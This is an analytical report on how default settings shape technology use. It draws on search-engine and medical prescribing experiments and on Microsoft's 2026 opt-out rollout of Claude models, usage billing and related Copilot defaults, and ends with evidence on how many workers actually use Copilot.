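A web browser sends searches typed in its address bar to a default search engine. Google's Chrome browser uses Google by default, and Microsoft's Edge uses Microsoft's Bing. Google has about 90% of the world search market. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 to find out how much of this share depends on defaults (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). They recruited Americans from an online survey panel and recorded their searches for two months through a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, of whom 96% used Google.

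One group of Google users had to state which search engine they wanted as their default and then received instructions for setting it. Bing's share of their searches rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. Most of them chose Google again when they had to think about it and had help with the settings, so neither inattention nor the trouble of switching explains why they had been using it.

Allcott and colleagues offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. The researchers showed them how to change the setting and gave them no further instructions or payments after the two days, so anyone who wanted Google back had to switch back themselves. Among those who had accepted, Bing's share was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. They had all been Google users, and hardly any similar users had picked Bing when asked to choose.

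### Forgetting to switch back, and learning to like Bing

People may have stayed with Bing because they forgot to switch back or because they found they liked it. To separate these explanations, Allcott and colleagues offered a larger group money to use Bing for 14 days, usually $10 but sometimes $1 or $25. Afterwards, this group had to actively choose a search engine, so nobody could stay with Bing through inattention. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched chose to keep Bing when the payments stopped.

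By the end of the experiment, Bing's share was 2.5% among people who had only made an active choice, 22% among those offered payment to use Bing for two weeks, and about 40% among those offered the two-day default change. The difference between 2.5% and 22% is the effect of having used Bing. Much of the difference between 22% and 40% is probably inattention, though more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, so more of them tried Bing. A survey at the end supports a roughly even split between experience and inattention. Of the people who still had Bing after the default change, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

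"Learning" here covers more than finding out how good a product is. When Allcott and colleagues asked people why they had kept Bing after the two weeks they were paid to use it, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (people could give both answers). Someone who is used to a product may be right to keep it, since switching again would be a nuisance, but habit isn't evidence that the product is better than the one they left.

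Allcott and colleagues built a model of these choices. In slightly simplified notation, the share of people who use the search engine that is not their default is

s = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

where φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the choice, q is how much better people believe the alternative to be (a negative number if they think it worse), and c reflects the cost of switching. S(q − c) is the share of people whose personal leaning towards the default is too weak to outweigh q − c. From the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that c is negligible and φ is 34%. On these figures, an alternative could never win more than 66% of users, even if everyone who paid attention preferred it. A default also affects q, because people who never leave it have no chance to correct a mistaken opinion of the alternative.

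The 34% is a rough figure, because two months of data can't distinguish people who will never notice a setting from people who will notice it next year. It is still a large share of a group that had received step-by-step instructions for changing the setting.

In a simulation, making Bing the default in every browser raised its market share by 39 percentage points. It also left users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly preferred Google stayed with Bing. A high retention rate for a default is therefore weak evidence that people are satisfied with it.

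The experiment also tested how people respond when Bing gets worse. For about half the people offered $10 to use Bing for a fortnight, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Those who accepted the offer clicked on the top result less often and rated Bing lower than people who saw the normal order. Yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a fall of up to nine points. An organisation that judged a tool by how many people kept using it could easily miss such a decline in quality.

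The participants were better educated than most Americans, and all searched on a desktop or laptop. Allcott and colleagues suspect that few joined from employer-managed computers, and say the experiment may therefore understate how hard it is to leave a default set by an institution. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google.

### Generic drugs

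Doctors are a closer match for professional staff, because they make decisions for other people and answer for the results. Many now write prescriptions in electronic record systems that fill in part of the form in advance. Hospitals can change what the system fills in, and several have measured the effect on prescribing.

In January 2012, two internal medicine clinics at the University of Pennsylvania changed their prescribing screen to show only generic drugs at first, the cheaper equivalents of brand-name medicines. Doctors could still opt out and order a brand-name drug. According to *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014), the share of generic prescriptions rose by 5.4 percentage points more at these clinics than at two family medicine clinics that kept the old screen (95% interval 2.2 to 8.7).

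In November 2014 the university's whole health system adopted a stronger version, in which the software changed every prescription to its generic equivalent unless the doctor ticked a box labelled "dispense as written". Mitesh Patel and colleagues found that the share of generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4%, as Healio's *Changing default options in EHR increases generic prescribing rates* (2016) reported. The 2012 and 2014 results are not strictly comparable, because they cover different drugs and clinics, but the designs probably explain much of the difference. A doctor who searched for a familiar brand name out of habit could bypass the 2012 default without meaning to, whereas the 2014 software changed that prescription to a generic.

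Doctors did opt out when they had a reason. Synthroid is a brand of thyroid hormone whose generic version can deliver a different dose. Doctors insisted on the brand 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for most drugs, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the university's hospitals. The default had less effect where doctors had a professional opinion than where they were indifferent, which is the pattern Jachimowicz and colleagues suggested for defaults in general.

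Patel and colleagues point out that pharmacies often replace brands with generics, so the tablets that patients received may have changed less than the prescriptions did. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports that after a new default was introduced for statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of prescriptions for a 90-day supply rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Hispanic patients had been 19.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get the longer supply, and the gap shrank to 6.9 points. As with the parents in Washington, the default made the most difference for people whom the old procedure had tended to leave out.

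### Opioid quantities

Opioid prescriptions are a harder test of the influence of defaults, because doctors usually have their own idea of how many tablets a patient needs. Opioids can lead to addiction, so hospitals have tried to reduce the quantity prescribed. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. At half the sites, the record system began to fill in 10 tablets, while the other sites kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank box.

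The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54% at the sites with the new default. It also rose from 28% to 36% at the sites without it, because doctors were generally becoming more cautious about opioids. After statistical adjustment, the default accounted for an increase of 7.6 percentage points and a reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription. Without the comparison sites, Bachhuber and colleagues would have credited the default with an effect about twice as large. The jump in generic prescriptions at Penn therefore calls for caution, because it rests on a before-and-after comparison, though a general trend is unlikely to explain an immediate rise to 98%.

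The effect in New York grew between six and 18 months after the change, as the share of small prescriptions rose by a further 2 points relative to the other sites. Unlike a pension default, a prescribing default applies again with every patient. Many defaults in office software also recur in this way.

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues measured how closely doctors follow a preset number. Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) describes how they randomly changed the default number of opioid tablets in two emergency departments every four weeks. They set it to 5, 10 or 15, or left the box blank, without telling the 104 prescribers. For each extra tablet in the default, doctors prescribed an average of 0.19 more. If they had always accepted the default, the increase would have been one full tablet.

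Of 15 comparisons between pairs of settings, eight went in the expected direction and six showed no difference. In the other, doctors prescribed more tablets when the default was 10 than when it was 12. But 12 was one hospital's original setting, used before and after the experiment and not randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect something else about the hospital or the period.

At other hospitals, defaults had little effect where doctors were already prescribing small quantities. In *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, Delgado, Shofer and Patel (2018) found that a 10-tablet default changed doctors' habits at two emergency departments but did not lower the overall number of tablets, which was already small. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* likewise reports a clear effect only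 where few prescriptions had followed national guidelines beforehand. The new default also saved keystrokes, including where prescriptions did not change.

Some doctors seem to read the preset number as advice. In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, a trainee surgeon said the number on the screen "probably makes us think" it is the right amount for the operation, and added that "we're very hardwired to believe Epic," a company that makes record systems. But the two hospitals in Montoy's experiment had started with defaults of 12 and 20 tablets, so at least one of those numbers wasn't a settled medical standard.

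### When an algorithm makes the recommendation

The hospital trial closest to AI concerned palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) studied 562 patients with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee. Each week, an algorithm scored patients' records to find patients who might benefit. At seven of the clinics, the doctor received a message explaining why the patient qualified. Unless the doctor opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason, a nurse called the patient to offer an appointment.

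Doctors let 89.5% of these referrals stand, and 62.6% of the patients whose referrals went ahead agreed to an appointment. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of all patients at these clinics had completed a visit, compared with 8.3% at the clinics where doctors had to make the referral themselves. The default had a large effect, but fewer than half the patients received the care because people other than the doctor also had to act.

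A doctor who did not reply may have agreed with the algorithm or may not have read the message. The US National Institute on Aging described another trial, in which clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of default orders for palliative care, and took this as a sign that they were likely to find the procedure acceptable. Inattention could also explain the low figure. In Tennessee, research staff also checked the records first and removed patients whom the algorithm had scored wrongly. This was sensible, but it prevented the trial from measuring overreliance on the algorithm.

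### What carries over to AI

In nearly all these cases, keeping the default was almost the same as using the technology. The text arrived on the parent's phone, the address bar sent the search to Bing, and the doctor signed a form that already had a number in it. Most of these people were also doing something they would have done anyway. Using an AI chat assistant takes more effort, because an employee has to remember that it exists, open it, write a prompt, and decide whether to believe the answer. The share of parents who kept their alerts, 95%, is therefore a reasonable guide to how many employees will have an assistant available, but not to how many will use it.

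Some AI features need much less effort. An email program might automatically show a summary above a long thread or put a draft in the employee's reply box. The prescribing trials are a better guide to these features, and they suggest that staff will often accept the AI's version when they have no strong opinion and change or reject it when they do. So whether the output appears automatically may matter more than whether the feature is on.

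The same distinction affects how people learn. The Google users who came to like Bing had first used it for days, and participants averaged about 11 searches a day. An icon in the Start menu doesn't give people that experience. A person who forgets to change a search default also keeps using the new search engine many times a day, while a person who forgets about a chat assistant doesn't use it at all.

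The evidence from earlier technologies applies more directly to administrators, because they decide whether to change a setting and do not have to use the feature themselves. If they resemble the school leaders, they will underestimate how many staff keep the setting chosen for them. Many will also leave a vendor's setting in place long after they meant to review it, if they behave like the people who had Bing for two days.

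## How does AI arrive already switched on in workplace software?

On 9 December 2026, Microsoft plans to switch on Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, inside Copilot for organisations in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) that have not chosen a setting for it. Copilot's default models come from another American company, OpenAI. Claude will be available alongside them, according to Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*. Microsoft has changed the default setting for Claude several times in fifteen months.

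### One switch, from first notice to deadline

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025 as an opt-in feature. Customers who turned it on had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms, according to the copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*. Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contracts and oversight. On 7 January 2026, Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most business customers, but left it off in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

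The European exception seems to have been mainly due to the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Microsoft excluded Claude from that commitment, and *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) suggested that Europe's default differed because Anthropic processed the data in the United States. The new setting started at "off" regardless of earlier choices, so European customers who had already opted in under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again.

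Microsoft weakened the exception in spring 2026 by introducing a narrower setting that allowed Claude only in Office programs, starting with Excel and PowerPoint. The setting was on by default for European organisations that became customers after 25 March and for some earlier customers. Those that kept the default would have data processed outside the EU boundary from 4 May, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. A European firm could therefore have had Claude in Excel for months without anyone there choosing it.

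On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), the executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would move Claude's processing inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna wrote that the setting "is disabled by default in the EU and EFTA" and that administrators could enable it, so someone who read only this announcement would have expected Claude to stay off if they did nothing. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that the default would also change to on. Administrators had until 9 December, less than five weeks after Lamanna's post, to prevent this.

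What happens on that date depends on the setting an organisation already has:

| Who may use Claude before 9 December | Who may use it afterwards |
|---|---|
| No selection made | All users |
| All users, but only in Microsoft 365 apps | All users, across Copilot |
| Specific users and groups | No change |
| No users | No change |
| All users | No change |

The change in the second row affects some organisations that did make a choice. An administrator may have chosen the apps-only option as a compromise. Microsoft is retiring that option and moving these customers to the widest setting instead of the narrowest.

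To keep Claude off, an administrator opens the Microsoft 365 admin center and goes to Copilot, then Settings, then "View all", then a page called "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". Someone who does not know what a subprocessor is could easily overlook that heading. The administrator can then give access to no one or to a limited group. They can still do this after the 9 December deadline, but staff may use Claude in the meantime.

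If nobody at a firm in Lyon changes the default settings, its staff can use Claude across Copilot and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Some features let people pick Claude themselves, but 90% of Copilot queries go through an automatic mode that selects a model for each task, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Millward (2026), *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Claude may therefore handle an employee's request without the employee choosing it, although Microsoft says that Copilot will show on screen when Claude is in use.

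This makes the supplier setting more like a search default than a new icon in the Start menu. The setting takes effect for people who already use Copilot without their having to learn anything or change their habits, but it does little to get the firm's other staff to start using Copilot.

The UK gets the same change on the same day, but without the new data protection. Anthropic processes the UK data in the United States, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), which cites The Register. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* reports that Microsoft had not announced a commitment to process it in the UK by 2 December. Microsoft can say that it has removed the reason for the old default in the EU, but that reason remains in the UK, as it did for European spreadsheets in May. Microsoft therefore cannot have treated local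 processing as a condition for switching Claude on.

### The assistant, its data, its supplier and its bill

The Claude setting determines which supplier's model may handle a request. Other defaults determine whether staff have an assistant, what information it may read or learn from, and how much it may spend. An administrator can find these settings in different places and hear about them in different notices.

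The automatic installation of the Copilot app is a default for the assistant itself. Another default is due at the end of January 2027, when, according to ChangePilot, Microsoft will make Cowork, Code and Autopilot visible to staff with Copilot licences. Employees who see Cowork may still need permission to use it, so administrators will probably have to answer access requests. ChangePilot advises them to set a policy for these requests before the change.

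Default settings for data use can be harder to notice because they add no new icon. Copilot's Enhanced Personalization setting, which is on by default, lets it remember how a person works. In October 2026 Microsoft added "Work Insights" for people with the paid version, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026). This lets Copilot also learn from each person's Teams chats, emails and meeting transcripts. Microsoft says it uses this information only to help that person and does not share it with other users.

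Administrators have been able to control this setting since May 2025. Microsoft has since expanded what it covers, and did not need a new decision from administrators who had already reviewed it and left it on. A law firm that wants Copilot to remember how its lawyers like their letters, but not to learn from their emails, cannot switch off one without the other for the whole firm. It can exclude a group of people, but only if the administrator sends commands to Microsoft's programming interface, which takes more knowledge than clearing a check box. Employees can turn personalization off for themselves in Copilot's ordinary settings.

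Another data default may depend on the type of customer. "Flex routing", which allows Copilot data to move outside the EU, is normally on unless the customer turns it off. Microsoft said it might be opt-in for large companies, schools and public bodies, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*. If so, the customers most likely to employ someone who reads the notices have the more cautious default, while small firms, which may have no full-time administrator, have to find the setting and turn it off.

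Microsoft also intends to turn on usage-based billing by default for small firms that buy new Copilot Business subscriptions through a reseller. Copilot Business is for organisations with up to 300 users, and its licence covers everyday use for a fixed price. Microsoft charges separately, in "Copilot Credits", for more demanding features, including Cowork, Code and Autopilot (Asböck, 2026, *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*).

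Microsoft has set a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026). *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026) values 4,000 credits at about $40, so a firm with 100 users could spend up to $4,000 a month beyond its licences, and a firm with the maximum of 300 users could spend up to $12,000. A firm whose staff never open the extra features pays nothing more. The default limit also protects firms, since without one the bill could go higher.

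Resellers can turn the billing off by setting the limit to zero. A salesperson at the reseller may therefore make that decision for many small firms, and may earn more if customers use more.

These settings look modest individually, but together they can put most of what a company needs to delegate work to AI in place before anyone there has considered whether to do so. Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out tasks, uses Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's documentation. It needs a supplier setting that allows Claude, and Microsoft bills it by use. If Microsoft keeps to its current plans, a small French company that buys Copilot Business through a reseller in spring 2027 and changes no settings will have Claude switched on, Cowork visible and a budget of about $40 a person for Cowork. Its staff might still need an administrator's approval, and somebody would have to give Cowork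 a task.

The combination also makes opting out harder. Microsoft warns that some features stop working if an administrator turns Anthropic off. An administrator who objects only to another company handling the firm's data may have to take Cowork away from colleagues who like it. Before 9 December, a European firm that has never used Claude can keep it off without losing anything it already uses, but a year later it may rely on features that need Claude for part of its work.

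### What bundling does to the price

A vendor that sells an AI assistant separately has to persuade each customer to pay for it. In January 2025, Google included Gemini in Workspace and raised the price, so customers who kept the office suite were also buying AI. Few organisations can drop the suite they use for email, documents and calendars over a modest price rise.

A hypothetical company with 1,000 staff pays $10 a month per person for an office suite, plus $20 a month per person for an AI add-on for the 100 who asked for it. Its monthly bill is $10,000 + $2,000 = $12,000. The vendor then drops the add-on, includes AI in the suite and raises the suite's price to $12 per person. The company still pays $12,000 a month, but all 1,000 staff now have AI instead of 100.

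A second company of the same size had chosen not to buy AI, and its bill rises from $10,000 to $12,000. A third had bought the add-on for everyone, and its bill falls from $30,000 to $12,000. The bundle saves money for any company that wanted AI for more than a tenth of its staff and raises the price for the rest.

Bundling can also remove the savings from switching the feature off. Under the old prices, the first company could save $20 a month for each person who gave up the add-on. Under the new prices, it saves nothing unless the vendor offers a cheaper plan without AI. Since the company has already paid for the feature, it may as well let staff use it.

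Microsoft's E7 package leaves customers more choice. According to Millward, it includes everything in the cheaper E5 package, plus Copilot, security products and software for managing AI agents. Customers who don't want Copilot can stay on E5. But some will buy E7 mainly for the security products and get Copilot with them. A count of paid Copilot licences then includes people whose employers bought E7 mainly for something else, which makes it a weaker sign of demand for AI.

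Usage-based billing gives the administrator a reason to watch how much staff use Cowork and to lower the limit, because every task it performs can add to the firm's bill. The vendor, meanwhile, earns more as customers hand over more work. Under a fixed price, heavy use uses the vendor's computing power and brings in no extra money, so the vendor needs only enough use to make the customer renew. A default that switches on metered agents therefore deserves more suspicion than one that adds a chat window, although metering also gives the customer a monthly record of what the agents cost.

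### Why vendors choose opt-out

Vendors explain these defaults in terms of what customers gain. Microsoft presented the January switch-on as a way of "offering choice between leading AI models". An employee whose administrator has enabled Claude does get more models to choose from. But Microsoft made the initial decision for administrators, who can reverse it, when it could have offered them the same models with the setting off.

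The main argument for default billing is simplicity. Microsoft announced the default to administrators in a notice that DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026) reproduces. Nicole Dezen, Microsoft's head of partner sales, said it should make new customers simpler to set up, with less "billing friction" (Millward, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, 2026). This benefit is plausible, because without the default an employee who tries to use Cowork might have to wait while someone arranges a way to pay. But that wait is also when a small firm would decide whether it wants to pay, so the default removes an occasion for making that decision.

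Microsoft is more open about commercial aims in its guidance on its ten recommended settings, where it says the right configuration helps move customers from "at-risk" to "healthy" states. "At-risk" presumably means at risk of not renewing, since Microsoft promises better retention on the same page. Microsoft says pinning Copilot to the taskbar reduces friction and increases adoption. Transcribing meetings gives Copilot text to summarize. Another setting lets users send feedback and diagnostic data, which Microsoft uses to improve the product.

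Microsoft says that customers who configure Copilot correctly show "measurable improvements in usage, engagement, and satisfaction". This is weak evidence that the settings cause the improvement, because an administrator who works through ten recommended settings probably works for an organisation that already wants Copilot to succeed, and may also have arranged training. A fair test would apply the settings to a random selection of customers and compare them with the rest.

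The guidance suggests how the motives fit together. When more people see Copilot, more people use it, which gives Microsoft more feedback and the customer more reason to renew. Redmond (2026) estimates in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that only about 7% of Microsoft 365's customer base pays for Copilot, which leaves plenty of room for growth.

Millward describes an October 2026 earnings call on which Microsoft gave investors no new total for Copilot users and instead emphasised revenue and growth in use. Nadella said that charging for consumption as well as licences increases the size of the market and the average revenue per user. He also said he did not want customers to waste credits, because "that doesn't serve anybody's purpose". A company can sincerely hold both views, since a customer who feels overcharged may leave.

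Competition explains why a vendor would want its assistant in place early. Like Bing in the search experiment, an assistant already inside the email program has an advantage over one that staff must open separately. Google can use this advantage in Workspace and Microsoft in Office, while a company without an office suite has to win over each customer.

With Claude, Microsoft is switching on a rival's models. In the week of the UK announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Sheets and other office tools that compete with Microsoft's, as Constantin notes. Berry says Microsoft added Claude to offer choice and to depend less on OpenAI. An opt-out default serves the second aim well, because Microsoft can move work between suppliers only for customers who allow more than one. If most European customers had left Claude off, Microsoft would have had less bargaining power with OpenAI.

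Most of this evidence about Microsoft's motives is circumstantial. The company benefits from opt-out defaults and says it wants more adoption, but its internal reasons for any particular setting are not public.

### Prominence, and the 2025 study of imposed AI

Vendors also design the screen to draw attention to AI features, because a feature can be on and still go unnoticed. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) studied these designs in *Imposing AI*. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features from 53 programs and apps. They included only software that had previously worked without generative AI, and only features that the vendor labelled as AI. They grouped the examples by strategy and compared them with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns, which steer people towards what suits the company.

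One group of strategies displays AI features more prominently than the functions around them. In the note-taking program Notion, AI took up nearly a third of the toolbar that appears when a user selects text, in the spot closest to the cursor. Acrobat Reader offered its AI assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar and a pop-up tip, and again when the user selected text. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the conversation list, where users could not remove it, while neglected conversations with friends moved down.

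A second group affects how people understand the technology. Vendors present AI features as magic or as a helpful assistant. Beignon and colleagues argue that this hides technical weaknesses and makes the features harder to resist. They contrast this publicity with how companies treat users' data. Users of the social network X had to take five steps to stop the company from training AI on their posts.

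WhatsApp may be the most consequential example of an AI default. People already used its search bar to find contacts and old messages when Meta, which owns WhatsApp, made the bar lead to its AI assistant as well. Users can therefore encounter the assistant through an existing habit, as they do with a default search engine.

Beignon and colleagues also point out that people may click on a prominent AI button out of curiosity or by mistake. If so, accidental clicks could account for part of a rise in recorded use after a redesign. They did not measure clicks, so they cannot say how often this happens.

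The study is good evidence that these designs exist in widely used software, including products from Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Meta, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers collected examples from programs they used themselves, from colleagues, friends and family, and through calls on the social network Mastodon, where people who dislike AI features had more reason to respond than people who hadn't noticed them. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is not representative, so they give no percentages. They were also already concerned about the environmental damage from AI, and chose cases to study how design might add to it.

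The word "deceptive" is more debatable. Vendors have always displayed new features prominently, and a user who finds a good tool because of a colourful button has lost nothing. Beignon and colleagues do not claim that designers intend harm. Their case is weaker when the complaint is only about a bright icon than when the vendor prevents the user from removing the feature, as on Snapchat, or puts it in the way of another task.

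The study helps explain how AI features available in workplace software come to be used. The vendor controls how hard a feature is to ignore and can redesign the screen later without changing the setting, so staff may find the feature harder to ignore than their administrator expected when leaving it on.

### Where vendors have pulled back

Vendors sometimes delay turning a setting on by default. The clearest example in 2026 concerns billing. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing for new Copilot Business subscriptions on 2 November, then postponed it to 1 December. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that on 4 November Microsoft postponed the change again, to some time between January and March 2027. Microsoft told its resellers that it was responding to their comments.

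The resellers had reason to object, since they would have to explain unexpected bills to customers. They also deal with Microsoft constantly, so they can complain in a way that an individual employee cannot. Even so, they won only a delay, and Microsoft still intends to make billing opt-out.

The new control over Copilot Chat is more substantial, because it made something close to mandatory into a default that administrators can change. They can restrict the Copilot app to certain users or groups, and everyone else gets what Asböck calls a "pre-Copilot experience", although he found error messages where Microsoft had apparently forgotten about a connection to Copilot. Administrators can instead keep the chat window but stop it from drawing on most of the organisation's own data, while leaving the other paid features on.

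The discussion in the Swiss Parliament earlier the same year may have contributed to this change, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Large customers may have been asking for the same thing in private. The cause of the July change to meeting organisers' AI controls in Teams, which Endicott reported, is even harder to identify.

Until spring 2026, Microsoft made administrators either allow an outside supplier such as Anthropic for the whole organisation or block it for everyone. Microsoft then announced that they would be able to choose particular users and groups. A hospital could, for example, give Claude to its communications office but not to staff who handle patients' records. Finer control can limit a feature's use, but it can also help the feature spread by making a small trial easier to approve.

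Microsoft has kept Anthropic's most advanced models in Copilot, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off by default everywhere. These models require Anthropic to store customers' data itself, mostly for up to 30 days, outside Microsoft's usual data protection terms. Administrators have to opt in to them separately, and the switch-on of 9 December does not affect them. Microsoft evidently considers a change in who stores the data, and on what terms, too large to make on a customer's behalf, but it does not set the same limit based on how capable a model is or how much work it might take over.

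Apart from the delay in billing, these retreats keep the same defaults but make them easier to change. A new off switch matters a great deal to an organisation that was looking for one, but Copilot Chat stays on in an organisation where nobody reads the notice.

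## Does switching AI on make people use it?

An organisation can turn Copilot on for all its staff and still find that few of them open it. The best evidence on what people do once they have the tool is a field experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, a randomly chosen half of whom got access to Copilot.

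### Six months with Copilot

The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when Copilot was new. Microsoft recruited the firms, and each firm recruited staff who did much of their work in email, video meetings and documents. Staff who got a licence could use Copilot or ignore it for six months, while the rest worked as before. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they measured behaviour using the software's logs rather than workers' recollections.

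More than 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, but only 1.6% used it every week. The average worker used it in 41% of weeks. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when people first got access, perhaps because they were curious or some firms held training sessions, and settled at about 37% in the last two months. A reported adoption rate could therefore be over 90% or under half, depending on whether it counts workers who ever used Copilot or those who used it in a typical week.

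The experiment randomised access to Copilot, not the default setting. No group of workers had Copilot switched off with the option of turning it on, so the results cannot show how many would have opted in. They do suggest an upper limit on the effect of a default, because most staff without a licence had no Copilot at all, whereas the keenest staff in an opt-in office would turn it on. If, hypothetically, 25% of the workers in the experiment would have turned Copilot on and used it weekly, an opt-out default would have raised weekly use from 25% to 37%, a gain of 12 percentage points. Whatever the true figure, the effect of a default on use must be smaller than the effect of access, unless nobody opts in.

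The participants may also have been keener than average. Their firms wanted to be early adopters and could choose which employees to recruit, so weekly use across a whole workforce might have been lower. However, Copilot has improved since 2024, which should raise use.

Access did change how people worked, mainly with email:

| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of having a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
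|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of time free of email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (may be chance) | +0.2 (may be chance) |
| Working in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (may be chance) | +0.2 (may be chance) |

The 1.3 hours saved by having a licence is an average over everyone who got one, including people who never used it. The 3.6 hours is an estimate for regular users, whom Dillon and colleagues defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Their method in effect divides 1.3 hours by the share of people whom the licence turned into regular users, which was about 36% (1.3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.36). It assumes that the licence saved no time for people who used Copilot less often. If they saved some time too, 3.6 hours is too high.

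In another version of the paper, which covers 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues report that "workers who used the tool" spent 3 fewer hours a week on email, and that having a licence saved 1.4 hours. Dividing 1.4 by 3 gives 0.47, so this version presumably counted more people as users. The headline figures of 3.6 and 3 hours describe differently defined groups. The effect of a licence hardly differs between versions, and is the better guide for an employer considering giving Copilot to everyone.

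People used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, where it can summarise what was said. Yet they spent as long in meetings as before, replied to about as many email conversations and completed about as many documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or divide up work differently.

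If that is right, Copilot should have changed meetings more for workers whose colleagues also had it. Dillon and colleagues looked for this effect but did not find it. However, firms could buy only 300 licences at the time, and the typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot. Even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, on average fewer than 40% of close colleagues had it. An opt-out default gives the tool to a whole office at once, so it could change shared work in a way that scattered licences did not. The experiment can't support or rule out this possibility.

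### Seats, and the people in them

Copilot has spread a good deal since then. In January 2026, Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats, each a licence for one person, among 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026). It had more than 20 million in April (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and told investors it had more than 30 million in July (Microsoft, 2026). The share of subscribers with paid Copilot doubled in those six months, from 3.3% to nearly 7%. Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot in October. By then it had 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

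A paid seat shows that an employer bought access for someone, but employers buy for various reasons. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in July that many customers were getting discounts of 20% to 40%. Others got Copilot as part of the E7 package, which sold millions of seats in its first two months. The accounting firm EY alone deployed E7 to 400,000 employees.

Seat counts also leave out Copilot Chat, which many business customers get automatically at no extra charge. Foley reports that, according to Microsoft, "multiples more" people use it than have the paid version. The paid version costs large firms $30 per person per month at list price, so the difference could reflect price as well as the default. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (2026) attributes the use of Copilot Chat to both, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

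### How many people with Copilot use it?

Microsoft told investors in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams", programs that many office workers have open all day. It gave no figure and did not define engagement. The next day, Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* repeated the comparison, citing the earnings call. "Engagement" might mean the share of licence holders who open Copilot in a week, or how often those who open it use it. If it means the latter, the claim could be true even if most licences went unused.

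Law (2026) pointed out in *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* that the public figures on Copilot had used three different measures within seven months. One was an outside estimate of about six million daily users in February, which covered the standalone Copilot app but not the assistant inside Office. Because the measures differ, the figures cannot be combined to show a trend.

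Microsoft also said that customers now reach "high usage" within days of deployment, when it used to take months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. A customer could pass that mark with far fewer than 80% of its staff using Copilot in a typical week. If 37% of staff used it each week, as in the experiment, and each week's users were a new random selection, about 84% (1 − 0.63⁴) would use it at least once in four weeks. In reality, the monthly share would be lower because many of the same people come back every week.

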